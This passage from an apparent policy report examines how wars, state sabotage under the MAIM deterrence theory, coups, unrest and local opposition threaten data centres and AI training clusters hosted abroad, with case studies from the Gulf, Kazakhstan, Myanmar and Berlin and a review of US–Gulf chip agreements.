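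Iran said it targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran work there for the US military. AWS declined to comment. The US military does use AWS for some of its computing, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for certain intelligence tasks, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). But that doesn't show that any of this work was done in Bahrain.

There are reasons to doubt that it was. The United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data in the country or on US bases unless they have special authorisation, and Just Security's researchers knew of no such authorisation for the Gulf, as Georgia Tech noted. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS kept all classified and sensitive government work in the United States, but that the Gulf sites might have held military contractors' data or other data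 not used in operations. Such data would be a much weaker basis for an attack than a system that helps choose targets.

The Iranian news agency Fars said that Iran had struck the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy operations. The law requires an attacker to establish a site's military role before attacking it, so this justification, taken literally, reverses the required order. The phrase may be a poor translation.

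*جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش*, an article from Mehr News, another Iranian agency, states the law more carefully. It accepts that the military importance of data centres doesn't make all of them lawful targets, and that an attacker must consider each site's actual role. It then concludes that Iran was justified in striking the ones that supported American operations. This assumes that the data centres Iran struck did support those operations, which is disputed.

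Russia's defence ministry makes a similar case, saying that the Ukrainian data centres processed intelligence or gave the armed forces high-speed internet. The second reason could apply to almost any large network building in a country at war. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI told mitk.am that strikes on data centres probably violate the law of war, and warned of the danger to populations that increasingly depend on digital services.

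None of this gives owners much protection during a war. An owner could refuse military customers and keep records to prove it, which would strengthen a later legal claim and might make some attackers hesitate. But attackers decide on their own evidence, which they rarely publish, and a court would examine the decision only after the building had been destroyed.

### The attack on Saudi oil in 2019

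Drones had already damaged an expensive, concentrated industrial site in the Gulf. On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil company Aramco's processing plant at Abqaiq and its oil field at Khurais. The attack cut Saudi output by about 5.7 million barrels a day, or roughly half. Saudi Arabia's American-made air defences didn't stop it.

Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it. In 2026, Iran's IRGC openly claimed its strikes on Amazon data centres, so an attacker may now want public credit for the damage it causes.

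Aramco recovered far faster than AWS, supplying customers from stored oil and restoring production to its earlier level within weeks. Stored oil could replace lost production because oil is interchangeable, but a company whose only customer records were in Bahrain can't replace them with another company's. Aramco also repaired its plant without further attacks of that size, while AWS faced new strikes in Bahrain in April and July.

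AI computing falls somewhere between the two. Nvidia chips of the same type are interchangeable, so in principle an owner can replace lost computing with capacity elsewhere. But computing can't be stored in advance, and hardly anyone keeps a large cluster idle as a backup.

### How far the lesson carries to AI training

The 2026 strikes mostly hit cloud sites, and none is publicly known to have hit a cluster that was training a frontier model. Cloud sites and training clusters differ in ways that affect how much damage an attack would do and why an enemy might want to carry it out.

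| | Cloud region | Large training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| What the public notices | Banks, payments and apps fail | Little or nothing at first |
| Where the work can go | Many small jobs can move to spare machines in other regions | The whole job needs another very large cluster |
| What the owner may lose for good | Customers' data, if every copy was in the region | Computing time, and any progress since the last checkpoint stored elsewhere |
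| Effect of losing one hall | Other halls keep serving customers | The job may stop, then restart on fewer chips |

Some findings should apply directly to AI data centres. AI chips need power and cooling like any others, and fire and water damage them in the same way. A drone costs a few tens of thousands of dollars, according to Thanh Niên's *Mục tiêu 'đắt giá' trong chiến trận thời AI*. If a $50,000 drone destroyed 1% of a $50 billion site, the loss would be 10,000 times the drone's price. AWS's experience also shows that a wealthy, competent owner may need many months to recover, even without having to replace half a million scarce chips.

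Permanent data loss is less likely to recur at a training site, because the developer can keep copies of the weights and training data in another country. The attack would still delay the model by the time it took to find another cluster of the right size.

It is harder to extrapolate to larger sites. Yandex's Kaluga campus draws 63 MW and covers 1.4 million square feet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. The imagined 1 GW site would draw 16 times as much power. A handful of drones would be unlikely to destroy all of it, but they might still disable it by hitting the transformers that feed it, which are slow to replace.

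The attackers' motives may also differ. Iran and Ukraine struck sites whose failure ordinary people noticed within hours, whereas the loss of a training cluster wouldn't interrupt everyday services such as payments. An enemy would choose a training cluster only if it cared about the future of AI or wanted to embarrass the United States and the host country. A cluster that only trains commercial models would also be harder to justify legally as a target than one running models for an army, because its contribution to military action would lie in the future and might never come.

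Iran has nevertheless named AI companies and sites as targets. On 11 March, a news outlet linked to the IRGC published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. They included offices and research centres as well as data centres, and belonged to seven American companies, among them Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran has also explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a project that was originally planned to cover ten square miles and is reportedly under review.

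In mid-October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres in the Gulf, and the undersea cables connected to them, would be targets if the fighting resumed. AWS had moved its customers elsewhere after the first strikes, but a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi would be impossible to move. Whether Iran attacked it might depend on decisions in Washington, Jerusalem and Tehran in which the UAE had no say.

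## Would a state sabotage a rival's AI facility in peacetime?

Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centres in wars they were already fighting. No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's AI cluster in peacetime, but some researchers expect it. The best-known argument for this is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a theory Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predict that if a state comes close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, its rivals will disable the project.

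Most of the debate is about the United States and China attacking clusters on each other's soil. An American company's cluster in a third country would be part of the same rivalry and might be an easier target.

### The argument for sabotage

The argument that a state would sabotage a rival's AI facility starts from the fear that the rival will gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate this argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists could develop weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including ones that made its rivals' nuclear missiles useless. They think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for a rival to close.

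Hendrycks and Khoja observe that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that once the United States had such a lead, nobody could hold it to its word.

Rivals would therefore watch each other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI labs remarkably lax, and point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. A government that saw a dangerous project would begin with covert sabotage. If that failed, it would escalate to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes, giving the rival a chance to back down at each stage.

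The final step is deterrence. If every government expects this response, none will begin a race. MAIM relies on disabling a project before it can do harm, unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation that governments build data centres away from cities, accept inspections and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals panic. Much of the burden of that policy would fall on the data centres' owners, because their sites would have to stay vulnerable.

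### Could a rival tell what was happening inside?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies probably couldn't judge a rival's progress well enough. Satellites can find large data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms, which satellites can't see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Monitoring also creates suspicion, because a spy who learns enough to judge a project may have learned enough to copy it.

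An owner could lose a cluster that only answers customers' questions because a rival state misjudged what it was for. In one example from AI Frontiers, American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. But a government that waited for better evidence might act too late, and if each side thought the other was about to attack, both would be tempted to strike first.

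Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence, whether or not governments adopt MAIM, and that inspections would reduce them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI work, argues that this is circular. A state would need a believable threat to obtain inspections, but it would need the inspections to know when to make the threat. The reply also gives owners little reassurance, because Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could push states into early or mistaken attacks.

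### Can anyone say where the line is?

Hendrycks's example of a red line, the point at which a rival would step in, is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is very late, since some researchers think superintelligence could follow too quickly for anyone to respond. Companies also hand over research to AI gradually, so there may never be a day on which a rival can say that they have crossed the line. Moving the line earlier doesn't solve the problem, because a model trained to write better software will usually also be better at AI research.

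According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. This is a good answer to those who say a red line must be precise. But both sides would know if a power grid had failed, and they could easily disagree about how much of a company's research its machines were doing. A vague line might therefore make a government more cautious but leave the owner of a particular cluster unable to tell when the cluster was in danger.

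### How long would the damage last?

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of sabotage against a rival's strategic programme outside open war. It damaged centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran. Experts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted it. Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, and MIRI says the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have.

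The worm slowed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it, but estimates of the delay vary widely. Officials in the Obama administration reportedly put it at 18 months to two years, while sceptics noted that Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

MIRI expects much the same for AI, since a developer can restart a corrupted training run from a checkpoint. In tabletop exercises, where players act as governments in an imagined crisis, the American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but MIRI's analyst had yet to see cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt development. The essay admits that the sample is small, and players' choices are weak evidence of what real damage would do.

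Physical damage could last longer. Large transformers are slow to replace, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. Sabotage can also destroy trust in a model that still works. Delaney notes that China could claim to have hidden malicious code in an American system, and that even a false claim might make the armed forces reluctant to use it.

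Whether it is worth delaying a rival's AI project depends on how close the race is. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If that were still the gap, sabotage that delayed the US project by six months would let China catch up, even if the project survived.

The same delay might not deter anyone. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have argued that stopping a project voluntarily is about as bad for a state as losing it to an attack, so the state may as well continue and hope to avoid one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still make a rival spend money on protection and might steer it towards less risky methods. But if Rehman and colleagues are right, owners face the worst combination, with governments both racing and sabotaging each other.

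### Would spreading the computing out defeat the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a developer could train a model across several sites, or underground, so that no single attack would stop the training. Mazarr similarly argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

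Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the most advanced projects need data centres too large and hot to hide easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from the race. The two sides are partly discussing different targets. A country's AI industry may have hundreds of sites, but only a few can run the largest training jobs. Dispersal therefore protects the industry better than it protects any one of those few sites, and it does little for an owner who has put half a million chips in one place.

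Separate sites can also fail together if they depend on the same grid or supplier. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists electricity, water, chips, data and skilled workers as things a rival could try to cut off.

If dispersal and better security worked, they might leave rivals with more dangerous options. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats missile strikes as a last resort. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect mutual sabotage to keep the peace only while rivals can see into each other's projects and damage them. They think both conditions probably hold today, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

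Some RAND researchers would rather make an attack pointless. Mazarr recommends spreading out, hiding and defending AI infrastructure, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to discourage conflict. Mazarr would add formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI programmes, but concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to be enough on their own.

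### Could the two sides keep it from becoming a war?

The risk of war may be the strongest reason for restraint. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy that it might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp what superintelligence could do. They argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. But both governments could believe they were acting in self-defence. An American president who considered the US project purely defensive would see Chinese sabotage as aggression and would be under pressure to respond.

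Delaney notes that states already accept cyberattacks as a normal part of their rivalry, whereas missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. This suggests that a state sabotaging a rival in peacetime would keep its attacks digital or deniable for as long as possible.

He also gives odds for a case in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur.

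| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance that such dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But his second claim already includes a six-month delay, so by his definitions the chance of attacks that cause one is 70% × 60%, or 42%, regardless of how the United States responds. Sabotage with smaller effects would be even more likely. These are one researcher's judgements, and he treats the claims as largely independent even though China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to retaliate.

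The danger of escalation also depends on where the cluster is. An attack on a site in Texas would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. If the same company's cluster were in a Persian Gulf country, the United States could less credibly threaten nuclear war over it, and the host might have little power to retaliate. A state would therefore risk less by sabotaging a site outside the United States, but it would also gain less unless the site was doing important work.

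### Proving who did it

On 26 September 2022, explosions in the Baltic Sea ruptured three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, built to carry Russian gas to Germany. Governments quickly agreed that it was sabotage but not on who was responsible. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in February 2024 without publicly naming a suspect. German prosecutors suspected a group of Ukrainians, but Ukraine's government has denied involvement. In October 2025, a Polish court refused to hand over one suspect, and the judge said that blowing up the pipelines would have been justified if Ukraine had done it in its own defence. Italy extradited another suspect to Germany the following month.

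It is not even clear that anyone meant to damage the four Red Sea cables whose failure disrupted internet traffic in 2024. CSIS notes that Yemen's Houthis were accused of cutting the cables but denied it, and that dragging anchors can also damage cables there. American officials thought some of the damage was probably done by the anchor of a cargo ship that was sinking after a Houthi missile hit it. If so, that damage may have been an accidental result of a deliberate attack on the ship.

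Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works without attribution, because a government that expects sabotage will be deterred regardless of who would carry it out. That may be true of the general threat, but they also want early, limited attacks to serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. An operator that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault won't know it has been warned. Even if it finds the sabotage, it may not know which state the warning came from.

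### Why promises and insurance cover it badly

A host government's promise doesn't bind a third state, and covert sabotage makes it hard to tell whether a third state was involved. Suppose a fire destroys the main transformers at the imagined 1 GW site. Investigators may need months to decide whether the cause was a manufacturing defect, an angry employee or a foreign intelligence service. Until they do, the home state has nobody to punish. The host has reason to call the fire an accident, since acknowledging sabotage would worry other investors and might oblige it to confront a stronger neighbour. If the host's own agents were involved, it could give the same explanation, and the owner would struggle to prove that the host had broken its promise.

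Insurance has the same problem because the cause of a loss can decide which policy covers it. A policy that covers accidental fire may exclude war or damage ordered by a government. Nord Stream AG, which owns two of the ruptured pipelines, sued its insurers in London for more than €400 million. In their 2024 defence, the insurers argued that the policy did not cover the explosions because a government, which they did not have to name, had probably ordered them.

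Under English law, an insurer that relies on an exclusion normally has to prove that it applies, so uncertainty about who carried out an attack can help the owner. It can also lead to years in court before the insurer pays. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks and to set out how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible, though they still need evidence to make that decision.

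The cover is also difficult to price, because insurers usually estimate risks from past claims and may have recorded successful covert sabotage as equipment failure.

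## What can coups, riots and local opposition do to a data centre?

Political trouble unrelated to AI can also stop a data centre in the host country from working. Protests or a coup can cut off its power, internet or staff. A new ruler can leave it running but give the operator different orders. Crowds or small groups can attack the site, its staff or the cables that feed it. Lawful opposition instead works through votes, courts and planning rules, and mostly affects sites that are not yet built.

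### Kazakhstan loses its internet

The best-measured case of unrest cutting computing capacity comes from Bitcoin mining. Miners run halls of specialised computers that compete for new coins by solving mathematical puzzles. Outsiders can estimate the miners' combined computing power, called the hashrate, so they can detect a large loss within hours.

When China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, owners moved many of their machines to Kazakhstan. The country's share of the world's computing power used to mine bitcoin rose from 8% in April to 18% in August, second only to the United States, according to BusinessLIVE's *Kazakhstan crackdown has outsize effect on bitcoin mining* (2022).

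In January 2022, protests over fuel prices in Kazakhstan grew into an uprising in which more than 230 people died. Cloudflare's *Internet shut down in Kazakhstan amid unrest* (2022) reports that mobile data began to fail on 4 January and that almost all connections went down the next day. By 7 January, service had returned three times, for about three hours each time, around the president's announcements.

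The miners could no longer exchange results with the Bitcoin network. *Kazakhstan internet shutdown sheds light on a big Bitcoin mining mystery* (Tully, 2022) reported that 12% of the world's hashrate disappeared within hours. BusinessLIVE reported a fall of about 14% by midday on 6 January, counting only large mining pools (groups of miners who combine their work). CoinDesk's *Major Mining Pools’ Bitcoin Hashrate Nears Recovery* (2022) reported a fall of 11% between 5 and 6 January, narrowing to about 2.2% by 10 January.

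So most of the lost capacity came back within five days. All three figures are lower than Kazakhstan's 18% share, perhaps because electricity rationing had already shut down some machines that autumn.

Samson Mow of the Bitcoin company Blockstream told Forkast.News that many miners seemed to have had no backup mobile or satellite link. Such a link would be less useful to an AI cluster that answers millions of requests, although it might let engineers abroad monitor the machines. At $8.5 billion a year, five days offline would waste about $116 million at the imagined 1 GW site.

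Kazakhstan's miners suffered more from the blackout and closures that followed. On 25 January, the south of the country and neighbouring Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan lost power for about 12 hours. The government then told most miners to stop, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023), which draws on three months of fieldwork there. By mid-March the authorities had announced the closure of 106 mining sites, 51 of them by force. A law allowing licensed mining took effect only in April 2023.

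Officials said the 51 sites had used undeclared or stolen electricity, but declaring a site did not always protect it. One owner told Estecahandy that police made her shut down her small sites even though she had declared them in 2021 and paid the special electricity rate. She said an officer laughed and told her they had found her because she had declared the sites. Undeclared sites she knew of kept running.

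The closures also suited President Tokayev, who was stripping his predecessor's circle of its assets. The authorities said publicly that the former president's brother and several of his allies were involved in mining. An AI company could be in similar trouble if its local partner belonged to the losing side in a power struggle, even if the company itself had stayed out of politics.

### Myanmar's army gives new orders

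Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. Soldiers broke into data centres around the country that night and cut internet cables, according to employees at three companies who showed Reuters photographs of the damage. Inquirer News' *How Myanmar’s military moved in on the telecoms sector* (2021), which carries the Reuters report, adds that staff at one site resisted and soldiers held them at gunpoint. The Japan Times (2021) also describes soldiers with rifles and wire cutters, who cut wires without knowing what they were for. Both accounts rely on unnamed witnesses, but they agree on the main points.

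Most of the internet was back within hours, and from then on the army mainly gave orders to the telecoms companies, making them block Facebook, then Twitter and Instagram. OONI's *Myanmar* (2021), which is based on network measurements, records a total shutdown of nearly 30 hours from 6 February and nightly shutdowns from 15 February. The army also secretly sent the companies lists of activists' phone numbers to block. When executives at Norway's Telenor and Qatar's Ooredoo protested, they were told that their companies could lose their licences.

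There was a warning in the months before the coup, when officials ordered telecoms companies to install equipment that would let the army listen to calls and read messages without the companies' help. Telenor publicly objected in December 2020. The orders came from a civilian ministry where former military officers were making the decisions.

Telenor had 18 million customers in Myanmar and decided to leave within months of the 2021 coup. It had already written off the business, taking a loss of $783 million in the first quarter of that year, according to KrASIA. *Myanmar citizen files data protection complaint against Telenor*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, gives the agreed sale price as $105 million. SOMO, which supports legal action against Telenor, says the customers' data passed to a buyer with links to the military.

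Former customers are now suing Telenor over its conduct before the sale. They say it gave the army data on at least 1,253 phone numbers. One belonged to Phyo Zeya Thaw, a rapper and member of parliament. The army asked for his call records on 31 October 2021 and arrested him on 18 November, according to SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military*. It hanged him in July 2022. SOMO says Telenor's own staff had judged that handing over the records was likely to lead to his arrest.

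A Norwegian court agreed in September 2026 to hear the customers' class action against Telenor. B.T.'s *Domstol åbner for søgsmål mod Telenor i sag om data til militærstyre* (2026) reports that Norwegian police charged the company with complicity in crimes against humanity the same week. In Norway, such a charge comes before any decision to prosecute. Telenor denies liability. Global Voices' *Norway’s Telenor telecom faces lawsuit for giving user data to Myanmar junta* (2026) quotes the company telling the media that refusing the army's requests could have led to imprisonment, torture or the death penalty for its employees.

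Telenor owned its network throughout, but this did little to protect the people who used it. The company had to choose between endangering its customers by obeying orders and endangering its staff by refusing. When it sold the business, the buyer got the same data. An AI company could face the same choice over records of users' chatbot conversations, which can reveal far more than a list of calls. A new government might also order it to run a model that searches intercepted messages to identify opponents.

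### Attacks by small groups

There seems to be no well-documented case of a crowd overrunning a large data centre, although crowds have overrun guarded embassies. A small group can do a lot of damage from outside the fence.

On 3 January 2026, arsonists burned a bridge carrying power cables in south-west Berlin. The fire destroyed five high-voltage and ten medium-voltage lines, UNITED24 Media (2026) reported, citing the German press. About 45,000 households and more than 2,200 businesses lost electricity, and engineers did not complete a temporary repair until 7 January, according to OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026).

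A far-left group called Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) claimed the attack and said its target was the fossil fuel economy. DW reported that federal prosecutors had opened a terrorism investigation. An earlier fire on high-voltage pylons, on 9 September 2025, had also blacked out large areas of Berlin. Transformers Magazine's *Militants claim arson attack on Berlin grid* also attributes that attack to Vulkangruppe, but the attribution remains unconfirmed.

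A data centre with backup generators could run through a four-day blackout if it got enough fuel. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so the imagined 1 GW site would need about 6 million litres a day, or around 200 road tankers. Those deliveries would be hard to arrange in Berlin in a normal week, and might be impossible in a country with roadblocks and striking drivers. Without them, the owner would have to shut down most of the chips.

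Armed groups may also want a site to keep running. Estecahandy reports that in July 2022 Kazakh police broke up a gang that had forced computer engineers to operate a cryptocurrency mining site near Almaty. A frontier AI cluster is harder to run than a mining site, but at either one it can be easier to capture the engineers than to obtain the passwords.

In the United States, the violence linked to data centres in 2026 mostly threatened people. After a shooting in Indianapolis, Heatmap quoted online comments that approved of it, including one calling for officials to be scared again. In April, federal prosecutors charged a Texas man over an alleged attack on a home. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* discusses the case as part of a wider hostility to AI. In June, the authorities foiled a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House. The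 accused group had listed data centres among its grievances, according to Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), though they were not necessarily the main motive.

The Soufan Center (2026), a research group that studies extremism, found that a small fraction of online posts opposing data centres made explicit and credible threats. Most of those threats were about sabotaging infrastructure, and fewer were aimed at individuals.

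### Lawful opposition

Peaceful opponents have stopped far more data centres in the United States than violent opponents have. At least 75 projects, together worth more than $130 billion, were delayed or cancelled in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, a research firm (Fortune, 2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same period. Some of the delayed projects may still go ahead, so the $130 billion is not all lost investment.

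Opponents usually complain about electricity bills, water, noise and the small number of permanent jobs. They go to town meetings and contest changes to zoning, the local rules on how owners may use land. About a dozen states have considered temporary bans on construction, and New York has adopted the first statewide one for the largest data centres. Opposition has started to appear abroad too. The Soufan Center notes that Malaysia had its first protest at a data centre construction site in February 2026.

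A moratorium on new sites leaves the chips in an existing data centre in place, but it can stop the owner from adding halls or power lines. It also makes building abroad more attractive. A company that leaves Virginia to avoid opposition at town meetings may end up in a country where residents have no lawful way to object, and it may not learn that they are angry until they are protesting in the streets.

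Clancy and Naugle suggest that a hostile state could use propaganda to amplify existing discontent with data centres and with the power and water projects that supply them, but they do not document a case. This possibility is a poor reason to treat residents with ordinary complaints as foreign agents.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast a coup?

Political scientists forecast coups by looking for patterns in decades of data on governments, economies and past unrest. Their models are fairly good at ranking countries by risk but poor at predicting the year of a coup.

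Andreas Beger and Michael Ward published test results for a coup model covering 2010 to 2019 on the website Predictive Heuristics. The model would rate a country in a year with a coup attempt as riskier than a country in a year without one 81% of the time. But attempts occurred in only 1.2% of cases, so even a good ranking produces many false alarms.

A stricter test is the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the forecaster lowers the threshold for raising an alarm until the model catches every coup. Random guessing would score 0.012 and a perfect model 1. Beger and Ward's model scored 0.047, about four times the score for guessing, but around 19 in 20 of its alarms would still be false.

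Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, tried to predict a wider group of events that also includes civil wars and mass killings. They used only three facts about each country: its type of government, its infant mortality and the number of years since it was last unstable. Their one-year model scored 0.108, about five times what guessing would score (about 0.02), but about nine in ten of its alarms were false.

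Turkey had a failed coup in 2016. A forecasting model described by Good Authority had not rated the country a high risk in 2015. Its forecast for 2016, which the researchers reconstructed afterwards from earlier data, ranked Turkey 26th of 161 countries for risk of any coup attempt. A data centre owner who avoided Turkey because of that ranking would also have had to avoid the 25 countries ranked above it.

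These forecasts cover only one or two years, but a data centre's buildings and power equipment might last 12, and small yearly risks add up over that time. The table assumes that the average risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the last.

| Event | Average chance in one year | Chance of at least one in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coup | 0.7% | 8% |
| Any coup attempt | 1.2% | 13% |
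| New outbreak of instability, as Baillie and colleagues define it | 2.0% | 22% |

Few owners would build in an average country, so it matters how countries rank on coup risk. The chance of a coup attempt in 12 years would be about 45% in a country with four times the average risk, and about 3.5% in one with a quarter of the average. The Gulf monarchies' infant mortality and years of stability would probably suggest low risk, but a model trained on past coups doesn't account for the effect of a war with Iran.

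The owner also does not necessarily lose the site in a coup attempt. In Myanmar, most of the internet came back within hours, and the lasting harm came from the orders that followed. But a coup forecast would not predict a fire like the one in Berlin.

An owner also cannot assume that a forecasting model will stay accurate for 12 years. Baillie and colleagues cite work by Bowlsby and others showing that models trained on one period can perform very differently in later ones. Public forecasts can also lapse. CoupCast, a well-known one, moved from One Earth Future to the University of Central Florida in 2021, and a relaunch was still in preparation for spring 2025.

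A forecast is more useful for decisions that the owner can revisit. Chips need replacing every three to six years, so the owner can check the country's risk again before sending each new batch. If the risk has risen sharply, the owner can delay the shipment and move out staff and copies of its data while the airport is still open.

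## What do diplomatic assurances promise, and what happens when they fail?

A diplomatic assurance is a government's promise to another government about how it will act, often with no court or penalty to enforce it. Before sending chips abroad, an owner might want the host state to promise that it won't seize the cluster, cut its power or demand the model weights. But the AI agreements made since 2024 mostly address the American fear that chips sent to the Gulf will end up serving China. No host government is publicly known to have promised in these agreements not to interfere with a foreign company's cluster.

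### What the AI agreements say

The best-known diplomatic assurance, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, is between two companies, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42. It accompanied Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft (2024) calls the agreement binding and says it was drawn up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. It covers cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The US government was not formally a party, so if G42 broke the agreement, Washington would probably have to respond by withholding chips. GZERO Media's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates* reports that G42 also gave the US government assurances about removing Chinese technology.

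The governments made their own arrangements in May 2025, during President Trump's tour of the Gulf. G42 was reportedly to receive a fifth of the UAE's 500,000 chips a year, with the rest going to American companies operating there. Saudi Arabia was to get about 1 GW of computing, starting with 18,000 chips. It signed a memorandum on AI with Washington that November. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* found that the announcements left out what Washington could inspect, who could use the chips remotely and what the penalties would be. If either side broke its word, the other had only blunt remedies. Washington could stop issuing export licences, while the Gulf states could freeze their payments, turn to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips.

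In November 2025, the US Commerce Department licensed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, or their equivalent, enough for a data centre of about 100 MW in each country. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not list them. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would monitor compliance. A licence gives Washington more power than the other agreements do, because Washington sets the conditions and can block the next shipment.

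The Pax Silica declaration, by contrast, commits its signatories to little. It affirms their shared interest in reliable AI supply chains, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. Japan and the United States signed it in December 2025, and the UAE joined in January. Ten more countries signed in June 2026, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

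| Agreement | Who promises what | Who checks | What can follow a breach | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement, 2024 | Both companies promise to meet security and compliance standards | Not clear from public descriptions | A contract dispute, or Washington refuses licences | Only descriptions of it |
| US–UAE and US–Saudi arrangements, 2025 | Washington promises access to chips, and the Gulf states promise investment | Not announced | Either side withholds what it promised | Mostly announcements and press reports |
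| Licences of November 2025 | G42 and Humain promise to meet security and reporting conditions | BIS | BIS revokes the licence or refuses the next one | A statement, without the conditions |
| Pax Silica, 2025 | Governments state shared aims | Nobody in particular | Embarrassment | Yes, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published it |

### The rule of July 2026

On 14 July 2026, the Commerce Department published a rule that moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, an export category for close American allies. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets certain buyers receive advanced AI chips without a licence: UAE government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends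 EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), disputed press reports that described the hardware as simply licence-free.

G42 no longer needs a licence or has to meet the security conditions that came with it. General bans on dangerous users and uses still apply. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must either become US companies by then or apply again.

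Nobody seems sure what becoming a US company would involve. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) suggests it could mean anything from registering in an American state to selling a majority stake. Emirati officials reportedly promised majority American ownership, but the political economist June Park, interviewed in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring the companies.

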